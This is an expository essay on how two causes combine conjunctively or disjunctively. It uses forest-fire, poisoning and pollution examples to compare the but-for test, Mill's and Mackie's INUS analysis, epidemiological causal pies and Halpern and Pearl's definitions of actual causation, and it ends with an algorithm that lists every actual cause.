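# Conjunctive and Disjunctive Causes, and How One Event Can Have Several

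## Two causes joined by "and" or by "or"

Two causes of the same event can combine in different ways. In a conjunctive structure, the outcome occurs only if both events occur. In a disjunctive structure, it occurs if at least one of them does. Philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and psychologists study the two structures together because a familiar test for causes gives different results for them. The test is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without the event. When both events occur, both count as causes in a conjunctive structure and neither does in a disjunctive one, even though the same things happened in each case.

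### One fire, two rules

Lightning strikes a tree in a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match there, and the forest burns down. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, describes two rules that could govern this standard example from work on causation. Under the conjunctive rule, the forest burns down only if there is both lightning and a match, because a fire from one source alone would die out. Under the disjunctive rule, either source is enough to burn it down.

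It helps to write the rules as equations. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not. Let M be 1 if the arsonist drops the match and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the forest burns down and 0 if it survives. Then:

- conjunctive rule: F = L and M, which is the same as F = min(L, M), the smaller of the two numbers;
- disjunctive rule: F = L or M, which is the same as F = max(L, M), the larger of the two.

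If C and A are any two input events and E is the outcome, the general forms are E = (C and A) and E = (C or A). The "or" is inclusive, so it covers the case where both events occur.

Two events that can each occur or fail to occur make four combinations:

| Lightning (L) | Match (M) | Conjunctive rule: F = min(L, M) | Disjunctive rule: F = max(L, M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (burns) | 1 (burns) |
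| 1 | 0 | 0 (survives) | 1 (burns) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 (survives) | 1 (burns) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (survives) | 0 (survives) |

The two columns differ only in the middle rows, where one event occurs without the other. The day of the fire belongs to the top row, where both events occur, so a complete list of what happened (lightning, match, fire) fits both rules. To tell the rules apart, someone would need other evidence, such as a day with lightning and no arsonist, or knowledge of how fire spreads through that kind of wood.

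### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot occur without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of water and oxygen, which are necessary for human life but not sufficient. A condition can also be both. A Cockney is traditionally defined as anyone born within the sound of the Bow Bells, the bells of a London church, so being born there is necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney.

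For events like fires, "necessary" and "sufficient" make sense only against a fixed background. Lightning is never sufficient for a forest fire on its own, since the wood must be dry enough to burn and the air must contain oxygen. Nor is it necessary for forest fires in general, because campfires start them too. But suppose the wood was dry, the air was ordinary and nobody had lit a campfire. Against that background, the conjunctive rule makes the lightning and the match each necessary but not sufficient, and the two together sufficient. The disjunctive rule makes each event sufficient and neither necessary, though the fire still requires at least one of them.

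The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sorts legal cases in the same way. In ordinary cases with several causes, each factor is necessary for the harm, but the factors are sufficient only together. In cases like the disjunctive fire, each factor is sufficient by itself and the factors are "only jointly necessary", so the harm would have been avoided only if all of them had been absent.

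### Causal models and setting a variable

Each of the two equations for F is a small causal model. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each one depends on the others. Anyone with the model can work out what would happen if a variable were different.

A gas grill, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), makes the procedure easy to follow. The grill has three equations:

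- gas level = gas connected × knob position;
- flame = gas level × igniter;
- how cooked the meat is = flame × meat on the grill.

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the cook presses the igniter and the meat is on, then the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat is cooked to level 3 (well done).

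Suppose someone overrides the grill and fixes the flame at 1, perhaps by burning a little kerosene in it. To represent this, the modeler replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = 1" and leaves the other equations unchanged. The meat then comes out at 1, meaning rare. The gas level stays at 3, because the flame doesn't affect the gas. Philosophers and computer scientists call this replacement "setting" the variable, or intervening on it.

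The equals sign in these equations therefore works in only one direction. In an earlier paper, *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl compare it to an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side determines the left. In the forest example, L and M determine F. If a helicopter crew soaks the forest and so sets F to 0, the lightning has still struck and the match still lies on the ground.

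When L is set to 0, the disjunctive equation F = max(L, M) becomes F = M, so the forest burns if and only if the arsonist drops the match. But the conjunctive equation F = min(L, M) becomes F = 0, so the forest does not burn, whatever the arsonist does.

Which events can count as causes depends partly on which variables the modeler includes. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, an event can be a cause only if the model has a variable for it whose value the model itself determines. Neither forest equation includes oxygen or dry wood, because the presence of both is assumed. Halpern and Pearl remark that someone studying fires on Mount Everest might well want such a variable for oxygen, and then the presence of enough oxygen could turn out to be a cause of the fire. The modeler also chooses what F records, which here is whether the forest burned down, but not where the fire began or how fast it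 moved.

### Actual and general causation

General causation concerns what one kind of event tends to bring about, as in "Smoking causes lung cancer." Actual causation concerns whether a particular event caused a particular outcome, as in "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year." Both examples are Halpern's. The general claim can be true even if the claim about David is false, since something else may have caused his cancer. Philosophers also call these "type" and "token" causation, respectively.

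The question of actual causation here is whether this lightning strike, or this match, was a cause of this fire. We already know that lightning and dropped matches can burn forests.

Halpern and Pearl argue that it is not circular to answer such a question with a model that already contains causal knowledge, because the two kinds of knowledge differ. The equations express general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires. The modeler combines them with the facts of the case to find the causes of a particular fire, such as one on June 10, 2000.

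We can't identify the actual causes from the equations alone. Under the disjunctive rule, the forest burns on a day with lightning and no match. M still appears in the equation for F, but it would be absurd to list the arsonist's staying at home among the causes of the fire. An account of actual causation needs a further test that uses both the equations and the facts of the day.

### The but-for test

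Under the simplest such test, the but-for test, C caused E if E would not have occurred without C. Lawyers named it after the question "but for the defendant's act, would the harm have occurred?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces the idea to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1748 of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Hume did not develop the idea, but in 1973 the American philosopher David Lewis built a full theory on it, starting from the thought that a cause makes a difference to what happens. Statements about what would have happened if things had been different are called counterfactuals.

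In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a U.S. Supreme Court case about employment discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch explained how to apply the but-for test: we alter a single factor and check whether the result is different. With a causal model, we can do this by calculation. We start from what actually happened, set the suspected cause to a different value, leave the other inputs as they were and solve for the outcome. If the outcome changes, the suspected cause passes the test.

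The test removes one input and leaves the others alone. Suppose the arsonist chose that day because there was a storm, hoping that lightning would be blamed. The test removes the lightning strike but keeps the match, without inferring that there was no storm and that the arsonist therefore stayed home. Lewis excluded this kind of backward reasoning, from an event to its causes, when judging whether one event depends on another.

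On the day of the fire, L = 1, M = 1 and F = 1. Under the conjunctive rule:

- set L to 0, and F = min(0, 1) = 0. The forest survives, so the lightning passes.
- set M to 0, and F = min(1, 0) = 0. The forest survives, so the match passes.

The fire has two but-for causes, which is not unusual. Gorsuch gave the example of a car accident that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure is a but-for cause of the collision, and the other driver's failure doesn't change that.

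Under the disjunctive rule the same two steps come out the other way:

- set L to 0, and F = max(0, 1) = 1. The forest burns anyway, so the lightning fails.
- set M to 0, and F = max(1, 0) = 1. The forest burns anyway, so the match fails.

Setting both variables to 0 gives F = max(0, 0) = 0, and the forest survives. The fire therefore depends on the two events together, but on neither alone. Andreas and Guenther (2022) give an example with the same structure in *Actual Causation*, where a neuron e fires if c or a fires and stays silent if both are off.

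All of this follows from the middle rows of the table, the only rows where the rules give different results. Removing one event from a day on which both occurred moves us from the top row to a middle row.

### A burnt forest and no cause

If the but-for test is the whole truth about causation, then under the disjunctive rule neither the lightning nor the match caused the fire. That is hard to accept, because the forest did not catch fire spontaneously. Both events occurred, and each was enough to burn it down.

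This result looks worse when compared with the conjunctive rule, under which a lightning strike too weak to destroy the forest by itself counts as a cause. Under the disjunctive rule, the lightning and the match could each have destroyed the forest alone, yet neither counts as a cause.

Too many things count as causes if any difference in when or how an event happens makes it a different event. By that standard, the fire depended on the lightning, because without the lightning there would have been a different fire, one that started in one place instead of two. Lewis considered a man who takes poison on a full stomach and so dies more slowly than he otherwise would have. By the same standard, eating dinner was one of the causes of his death. Most people would say that the poison killed him and that dinner only affected how long it took.

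The other obvious reply is that the lightning and the match caused the fire as a pair. That fits the calculation with both variables at 0, but it leaves open whether the lightning by itself was a cause, and whether the arsonist caused anything. Courts have generally held people in his position liable. Where each of two wrongdoers did enough to produce the harm alone, both are liable.

Outcomes with a spare cause come in two main kinds. In symmetric overdetermination, two events occur, each sufficient for the outcome, and neither stops the other from taking effect. Examples are the forest fire under the disjunctive rule and a window shattered by two stones that hit it at the same instant.

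In preemption, one event causes the outcome and thereby stops a backup that would otherwise have caused it. For instance, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds his fire when he sees the first pull her trigger.

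## A forest fire that needed both lightning and a match

The fire needed both the lightning and the match, so it would not have happened if either had been missing. Each therefore passes the but-for test, and the fire has two causes in the plainest sense. The test can fail when a spare cause would have produced the effect anyway, but the conjunctive rule excludes spare causes.

### Equal standing

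Philosophers and computer scientists have written more elaborate definitions of actual cause, mostly to deal with spare causes, and these give the same result here. Halpern compares three versions of a definition that he and Pearl first proposed in 2001. Each version lets us hold other variables at chosen values during the but-for test, but they differ over which values we may choose. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three, because if removing the event already changes the outcome, we don't need to hold anything fixed.

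Each version also requires that a cause include nothing unnecessary. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" should not count as a further cause. In the forest fire, the lightning and the match each pass the test alone, so the pair contains more than the test requires. Oddly, these definitions count each one as a cause, but not the two together.

The equation F = min(L, M) stays the same if we swap L and M, so it gives no reason to think the match mattered more than the lightning. Someone who calls the arsonist "the" cause must rely on other facts, such as that he broke the law or that arson is rarer there than storms. People tend to name the unusual or rule-breaking event, but this tendency reflects how they choose among causes.

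### Mill's whole set of conditions

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill objected to choosing one cause in this way. In *Of the Law of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), he imagined a person who eats a certain dish and dies, and who would have lived without it. We would say that the dish caused the death, though other people might eat it unharmed. The death resulted from the dish together with the person's constitution, state of health and perhaps even the weather. "The real Cause, is the whole of these antecedents," Mill wrote. We single out the dish because the other conditions were already in place when the person ate it, but those conditions were just as necessary.

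Mill noted the "capricious manner" in which people choose one condition and call it the cause. In ordinary speech we can correctly say that a stone sinks in water because of the earth, because it is close enough for the earth to pull it, or because it is denser than water. We can even name an absence as the cause, as when we say that an army was surprised because the sentinel was off his post, although his absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. For Mill, the full cause therefore includes negative conditions, which he summed up as the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect.

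In the forest, the full cause would be the lightning, the match, the dry wood, the air, the lack of rain and the lack of a helicopter crew. Mill was right that these are equally indispensable. The lightning can still be a cause, because Mill objected to naming one condition and leaving out the others, and a person who lists both the lightning and the match is not doing that. Whether "cause" should mean the whole set of conditions or one of them seems to be mostly a question about words. People conducting a trial or a fire inquiry need the individual conditions, because they are asking about particular things that someone could have done differently.

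### Mackie's short-circuit

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the members a precise definition. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, describes a house that catches fire. Experts investigate and conclude that an electrical short-circuit caused it. He asks what they can mean by this, and reaches his answer in four steps:

1. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire. A short-circuit elsewhere or an overturned oil stove could have started one.
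2. It was not sufficient either. With nothing flammable nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place, the house would not have caught fire.
3. It belonged to a set of conditions that was sufficient: the short-circuit, flammable material nearby, no suitable sprinkler and no doubt many others. Without the short-circuit, the rest of the set would not have produced the fire.
4. That set was not necessary, because the fire could have started in other ways.

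The short-circuit was thus an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. Mackie called this an INUS condition, from the initials.

Let A be the short-circuit, B the flammable material and C the sprinkler. The set "A and B and not C" is sufficient for the fire, and it is minimal because removing any one condition would leave the rest insufficient. The house catches fire if and only if this set or some other minimal sufficient set is complete. If X stands for the other conditions in A's set and Y for all the other sets, the formula is "(A and X) or Y". To say that the short-circuit caused the fire is usually to claim that A appears in such a formula, that A and X were both present, and that no set without A was complete. Anyone who disputes the experts' finding has to challenge one of these claims.

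The experts don't need to know everything that X and Y contain. Mackie thought this was a strength of the analysis because it fits what we know about many causes. For example, we know that eating sweets causes tooth decay, even though some people have resistant teeth and we can list the other conditions only roughly.

The forest fire fits the formula. Suppose that a runaway campfire, K, could also have burned the forest down, so that F = (L and M) or K, but nobody lit a campfire that day. The lightning and the match are each insufficient alone but necessary parts of the pair, and the pair is sufficient but unnecessary for the fire. Under the bare conjunctive rule there is no K, so the pair is necessary as well as sufficient. To cover such cases, Mackie required only that a cause be "at least" an INUS condition. The NESS test, which some lawyers use, developed from the same idea.

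Mackie's analysis, however, counts some things as causes that are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) gives the example of factory hooters that sound in Manchester at five o'clock, just before workers in London go home. Combined with suitable other conditions, the hooters meet his formula for a cause of the Londoners' leaving, although both are effects of its being five o'clock. The same problem arises in the forest. If there is thunder exactly when there is lightning, then "thunder and match" is also a minimal sufficient set for the fire. A causal model avoids this because the equation for F contains L and no variable for thunder, and silencing the thunder would not stop the fire. Mackie later required a cause to be prior to its effect in a special causal sense, but he did not think he had explained that sense successfully.

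### Why the shares do not add up to 100 percent

Suppose the fire destroyed 1,000 hectares, and we want to know how much of the damage was due to the lightning and how much to the match. Without the lightning, all 1,000 hectares would have survived, so the lightning accounts for all of the damage. By the same reasoning, so does the match, and the two shares add up to 200 percent.

The total exceeds 100 percent because each hectare needed both the lightning and the match to burn, so it is counted once for each. Counting the dry wood as well raises the total to 300 percent. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, make the same calculation for a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch in the "on" position, a power grid and a power source. Each is fully responsible for the light, which gives "500% causality".

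Shares do add up when each cause produces its own part of the outcome. Imagine that a wide river divides the forest, and that the lightning burns 400 hectares on one bank while the match burns 600 on the other:

| What occurs | Both needed: hectares burnt | Separate fires: hectares burnt |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning and match | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lightning only | 0 | 400 |
| Match only | 0 | 600 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

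When the lightning and the match start separate fires, two ways of measuring the lightning's share agree. Adding the lightning to an untouched forest burns 400 hectares, and removing it from the day of the fire saves 400. When the fire needs both events, the two measures disagree. Adding the lightning alone burns nothing, while removing it saves all 1,000 hectares. The same is true of the match, so the two shares add up to 0 by the first measure and 2,000 by the second, although 1,000 hectares burned.

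The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this contrast with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, Lewontin (2006) concludes that when causes interact to produce a single event, we cannot assign amounts to them.

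We can still adopt a rule for dividing the damage. One rule averages the two measurements, which gives the lightning and the match 500 hectares each. Another assigns all 1,000 to the arsonist, because only he could have chosen otherwise. There may be good reasons for either rule, but they come from our purposes in dividing the damage, since the equation and the facts of the day are compatible with both.

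### A gene and a diet

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of disease causation that closely resembles Mackie's. A "sufficient cause" is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each condition in the set is a "component cause". A disease can have several sufficient causes, which epidemiologists often draw as pies with the component causes as slices.

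Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate the overlap with invented rates of head and neck cancer. For every 100,000 people followed for a year, there is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If these differences are entirely causal, removing smoking among people who do both would cut their cases from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75 percent of them. Removing alcohol would cut them to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67 percent, and the two shares add up to 142 percent. Removing both habits would prevent 11 cases, while the separate counts of 9 and 8 add up to 17. So if neither habit ever protects anyone, at least 6 of the 12 cases appear in both counts. Those cases have a conjunctive structure, since removing either habit would have prevented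 them.

Overlooking that one event can have several causes can spoil an argument about policy. In the 1970s, scientists at the U.S. National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures accounted for as much as 40 percent of cancer. Some critics replied that much less than 40 percent remained after subtracting the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because one cancer can have both smoking and asbestos among its causes. The 40 percent estimate could still be wrong, but the critics' subtraction doesn't show that it is.

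Phenylketonuria, or PKU, is a purer example. People with two copies of the mutation lack an enzyme that processes phenylalanine, an amino acid in ordinary food. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, phenylalanine then builds up in the blood and causes intellectual disability, but a carefully restricted diet can prevent this. The equation is conjunctive: disability = mutation and ordinary diet. There would be no cases without the mutation and none without the diet, so each accounts for 100 percent of them.

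Doctors nevertheless regard PKU as a classic genetic disease. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2019), in *Educational note*, explain that this is because almost everyone eats plenty of phenylalanine and few people have the mutation, so the mutation accounts for practically all the difference between people who develop the disease and those who don't. Yet the treatment is a change of diet. Wensink and colleagues imagine another planet where everyone has the mutation and only some people eat phenylalanine. Diet would account for all the differences there, although the disease would work in the same way.

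So we can say how much of the variation in this population the gene explains, but the answer changes with what people eat. To say how much of this patient's disability was due to the gene, we first have to choose a rule for dividing an outcome that needed both causes, as with the hectares.

### Oxygen and the arsonist's birth

If every indispensable condition is a cause, then oxygen was a cause of the fire. So were the arsonist's birth and his grandparents' first meeting, since without them there would have been no match. Counting all of these as causes may seem to misuse the word.

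One reply is that something can be a cause without being worth mentioning. Mill observed that when a man slips on a ladder and dies, we say that the slip killed him and leave out his weight, which was just as necessary. We leave it out because everyone knows he had weight. Oxygen goes unmentioned for the same reason. If a fire broke out in a chamber that engineers keep free of air, we would immediately name the leak that let oxygen in. Oxygen is equally necessary to both fires, so the difference in what we mention must come from what we took for granted.

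Mackie held that something is a cause only relative to a "causal field", the background within which someone is looking for a difference. "What caused this man's skin cancer?" may mean "Why did he develop it now and not earlier?", and the answer may be a dose of radiation. It may also mean "Why did he develop it when other men with the same exposure did not?" Radiation cannot be the answer to that question, because all the men in the field were exposed to it. Similarly, if the field is forests surrounded by ordinary air, oxygen is not a cause of a fire. Mackie admitted that it is often arbitrary whether we treat a feature as part of the field or as a possible cause, though we cannot treat it as both at once.

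The arsonist's birth is a harder case. "His birth caused the fire" sounds false to most people, and it is difficult to think of a conversation in which it would sound right. But anyone who denies that the birth was a cause must say when, between the birth and the match, the causes of the fire began. Lawyers avoid this problem by looking among the indispensable conditions for a "proximate" cause, one more directly connected to the harm. That test may well exclude the arsonist's birth, but it gives no reason to exclude the match.

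## A forest fire that either event would have started

When either event is enough to burn the forest, neither passes the but-for test, because the other would still have started the fire. But if the arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the lightning. Halpern and Pearl based their definition of actual causation on this kind of dependence, allowing the but-for test to be run in circumstances that differ from the real ones. They call such a change a contingency, in which other variables are held at chosen values while we test whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), the idea is roughly that a cause is a but-for cause once we take some further condition as given.

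The hard part is deciding which contingencies to allow. If we allow too few, the forest fire still has no cause, and if we allow too many, events that contributed nothing count as causes. Halpern and Pearl gave one answer in 2001 and a stricter one in 2005, and Halpern gave a third in 2015. All three are still in use. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) presents them side by side in its treatment of fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace how component failures combine.

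### Three conditions

Let X = x be the suspected cause and φ the outcome. In the forest, X = x might be L = 1, and φ is F = 1. The expression [X ← x′] φ means that φ holds once we set X to the value x′. In a given model and a given background, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. Both occurred: X = x and φ are true.
2. The outcome depends on the event under some contingency: there is another value x′, and a set W of other variables with values w, such that [X ← x′, W ← w] not-φ.
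3. The cause is minimal: no smaller part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2.

X can be a single variable or several, so a cause can be a combination of events. If W is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test.

Condition 2 alone is too permissive, because it would count a throw as a cause of a bottle breaking even if the rock arrived after another had already broken it. The 2001 and 2005 versions therefore also require that the event be enough to bring about the outcome while the contingency is in place. The 2015 version instead restricts which contingencies are allowed.

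| Version | Values allowed in the contingency | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | any | With X at x and W at w, φ still holds, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values |
| 2005 | any | The same, and φ must also hold if we put only part of the contingency in place |
| 2015 | actual values only | none |

Let Z be the variables outside W and z their actual values. The 2001 check is [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z. The 2005 check is [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z and every subset W′ of W. The 2015 version needs no such check because the equations reproduce what happened when X and everything else we hold fixed keep their actual values.

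Halpern uses an execution to show why the 2001 version had to change. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, C loads and shoots his own, and the prisoner dies. A's loading played no part in the death, but the 2001 version counts it as a cause because, in the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A does not. The 2005 version also requires the prisoner to die when A loads the gun and only part of this contingency holds. If C does not shoot and B, as in the actual case, does not either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading fails the check.

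### Two causes under the 2001 and 2005 versions

On the day of the fire L = 1, M = 1 and F = max(L, M) = 1. To test the lightning:

1. The lightning struck and the forest burned, so condition 1 holds.
2. Take the match as the contingency and set M to 0. If we now set L to 0 as well, F = max(0, 0) = 0. The forest survives, so under this contingency the fire depends on the lightning.
3. Put the lightning back and leave the match out. F = max(1, 0) = 1, so the lightning is enough, and the 2001 check succeeds. For the 2005 check we also undo the contingency and return M to 1. F = max(1, 1) = 1, so that succeeds too.
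4. The lightning is a single event, so nothing in it is superfluous.

The lightning is therefore a cause of the fire. The equation is symmetric in L and M, so the same steps with the two swapped show that the match is also a cause. Minimality rules out the lightning and the match together as a further cause, as it did for the conjunctive fire.

The fire has the same two causes as when it needed both events. Halpern and Pearl, who used two arsonists instead of an arsonist and a storm, accepted this result. They allowed a contingency contrary to fact because the fire's dependence on each match is "latent", hidden by the other match, and we have to remove that other match in thought to see it. For them, the two structures differ in how well one match explains the fire. Mentioning one match explains the fire reasonably well if either was enough, but if both were needed, it leaves people asking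 how a single match burned down a forest.

One could instead say that the fire was caused by "the first match or the second", since it would not have happened without at least one of them. Halpern and Pearl ruled out causes of this form. They argued that once we know all the relevant facts, "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did. They admitted that they had no strong intuition about this.

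They also considered a stricter version of the further check, in which the event would have to produce the outcome whatever values the variables in the contingency took. Suppose either arsonist could also have felt guilty and called the fire department, which would have saved the forest regardless of what the other did. Neither match would then be enough if the other arsonist called, so under the stricter check only the two matches together are the cause. Halpern and Pearl thought it strange that the mere possibility of a call should keep each match from being a cause by itself, and they did not adopt the stricter check.

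### One cause in two parts under the 2015 version

Under Halpern's 2015 version the pair is the cause even if nobody can telephone. The steps are:

1. Set L to 0 and hold nothing else. This is the but-for test, which the lightning fails.
2. Set L to 0 and hold M at its actual value, 1. The forest still burns. We may not hold M at 0, because the arsonist did drop the match. No permitted contingency is left that could help, so the lightning is not a cause.
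3. By the same reasoning, the match is not a cause.
4. Set L and M both to 0, and the forest survives. The pair "L = 1 and M = 1" meets condition 2 with no contingency at all.
5. Neither member meets it alone, so the pair is minimal. It is an actual cause, and the only one among combinations of lightning and match.

Halpern calls each member of such a combination "part of a cause", so the lightning and the arsonist's match are each part of a cause of the fire. The but-for test did not count the match as a cause, while the earlier versions of the definition counted it as a cause by itself.

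Halpern's general motive for the 2015 version was that when we argue about who broke a bottle, we point to what actually happened, such as whose rock hit it. He therefore wanted to test causes only against facts that actually held. In the forest, F changes only if both L and M change, so neither one alone makes the difference. He thinks the 2015 version arguably has the merit of separating the two fires, since it gives two causes when both events were needed and one cause with two parts when either was enough. He thinks the earlier versions arguably have the merit of calling the lightning and the match each a cause. He knows of no way to show that any definition is the right one, and says the most we can do is show that a definition is useful.

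Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier ones, so the versions disagree less than they seem to. He suggests that it is often right to read "part of a cause" as "cause", because what we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in his sense.

The theorem does not hold in the other direction, as another of his examples shows. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The causes depend on how much pollutant is enough to kill them:

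| Enough to kill the fish | Causes, 2001 and 2005 versions | Causes, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg (both companies needed) | A and B, separately | A and B, separately |
| 80 kg (A alone enough, B alone not) | A, and sometimes B | A |
| 50 kg (either enough) | A and B, separately | A and B as a pair |

In the middle row, whether B is a cause under the earlier versions depends on how much A could have dumped. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B never makes a difference. If A could have dumped 50, B is a cause, because had A done so, the fish would have died with B's 60 kilograms and lived without them. Under the 2015 version, B is neither a cause nor part of one. Halpern is not sure which answer is right. He notes that the law would typically call B a contributing cause, but it is odd for that to depend on amounts that A never dumped.

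An example about an antidote makes it harder to trust intuitions about the forest fire. An assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard, not knowing this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and the victim drinks it and survives. Survival required either no poison or an antidote, and both conditions held. The rule is again disjunctive, so the earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the survival, just as they count the lightning as a cause of the fire. Most people would disagree. The 2015 version makes the antidote part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Halpern finds that reasonable, though he grants that intuitions may differ, and suggests that we may not look for a cause of something we expected all along. Anyone who thinks that the lightning caused the fire but the antidote did not cause the survival needs something besides the equation to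 tell the two cases apart.

### Extra variables

The 2015 verdict on the forest depends on there being nothing else in the model to hold fixed. An anonymous reviewer of Halpern's paper suggested adding three variables:

- lightning only = L and not M;
- match only = M and not L;
- both = L and M.

The forest burns if any of the three is 1. This model gives the same outcome as the original for every combination of lightning and match. But "match only" was 0 on the day of the fire, so under the 2015 version we can hold it at that actual value.

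| | What happened | Set L to 0 | Set L to 0 and hold "match only" at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lightning only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Match only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last column the forest survives, so the lightning is a cause by itself. Holding "lightning only" at 0 and removing the match shows that the match is a cause too. These are the same results that the earlier versions gave.

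The model can instead include only "match only", without the other two variables. The forest then burns if L or "match only" is 1, so it still burns for exactly the same combinations of lightning and match. If we hold "match only" at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, the forest survives, so the lightning is a cause. If we remove the match, the lightning still burns the forest, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The match is neither a cause nor part of one. All three versions give these results. The 2001 and 2005 versions also let us test the match with the lightning removed, but the match fails their further check, because the forest survives with the match in place once "match only" is returned to 0.

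Halpern regards this as "a feature of the modified definition, not a bug". He argues that if the three variables are in the model, then we evidently care how the fire came about. The lightning was part of the reason that both sources started it together. Without the lightning there would still have been a fire, but by a different mechanism. The variables could also record the fire's intensity, if two sources make it fiercer. In the original model we do not care about such details. If we add only the "match only" variable, we care only whether the fire was due to the lightning, and the match made no difference to that.

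### Who chooses the variables?

If the arsonist were on trial, his lawyer could add the variable "match only" and conclude that the lightning was the sole cause. The prosecutor could add "lightning only" instead and, by the same steps, conclude that the match was. They would agree about the weather, the match, the wood, and which combinations of lightning and match would have burned the forest, so whoever chooses the variables seems to decide the case.

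Halpern and Pearl anticipated the complaint. They make all their claims about causes relative to a model, and they hold that this moves the dispute to "the right arena", where people argue over which model better represents the situation. They say that lawyers and everyone else already argue this way. That is a good reply when the models differ about something that evidence could settle. If the flames from the lightning had swept over the match before it caught, a model in which the match comes second would describe the event better than one that treats the two alike, and an investigator might find traces of that order.

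It is a weaker reply to the lawyer and the prosecutor, whose models differ only because they care about different things. Halpern defends the extra variables by appealing to what we care about, so he seems willing to let the answer vary with our interests. That is unacceptable to someone who thinks it is a fact about the forest whether the arsonist caused the fire. Halpern and Pearl were also uneasy about adding a variable that records which of two people's rocks shattered a bottle. They wrote that this "borders on cheating", because the answer is nearly in the model already.

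The extra variables are also hard to interpret. The last column of the table describes a day with a match and no lightning on which "match only" is 0. If "match only" is just shorthand for "there was a match and no lightning", such a day is impossible. It makes sense if the variable stands for a process, such as a blaze spreading from the match alone, which a firefighter could have put out. We can therefore add such a variable only if we believe there was a separate process in the forest that someone could have interfered with, and whether there was depends partly on how fire behaves.

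Rosenberg and Glymour's review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* describes a case where the choice matters more. A gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Any one shot would have been enough to kill. In the model with a single follower, the follower shoots if the leader does, and the victim dies if either of them shoots. If the leader had not shot, neither would the follower, and the victim would have lived, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. If the follower had not shot, the leader's bullet would still have killed the victim. The follower's shot is not a cause or part of one under the 2015 version, because the leader's shot meets the conditions alone and the pair is therefore not minimal. Halpern accepted this result in correspondence with the reviewers. They call it "morally intolerable" and say we should reject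 any theory that leads to it, unless some general principle separates responsibility from causation.

The three extra variables also solve the problem here. If the model includes "leader only" and we hold it at 0, the victim survives when the follower does not shoot, so the follower is a cause. He is already a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions without these variables, since those versions let us suppose that the leader held his fire while the follower still shot. The 2015 version therefore counts the follower as a cause only if the model includes the manner of death, and the definition does not require this.

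### A program that lists every cause

The causes in a small model like the forest fire are easy to find by hand. In larger models, testing every set of suspected events with every set of variables held fixed soon becomes impractical. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that lists all the actual causes of an outcome under the 2015 version. The paper uses that version partly because checking whether an event is a cause is computationally easier than under the 2001 version. Earlier programs either returned one smallest cause or could not guarantee their answers. For a conjunctive fire, a program that returns one smallest cause might return the lightning and leave out the match.

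The algorithm, called TrAC, works backward. It first uses the equations to find every combination of values compatible with the outcome not occurring. It then takes each set of variables that someone could intervene on and divides it into suspected causes and variables held at their actual values. A division passes if one of the combinations found in the first step fits both the division and the actual background. Finally, the algorithm discards any cause that contains a smaller one.

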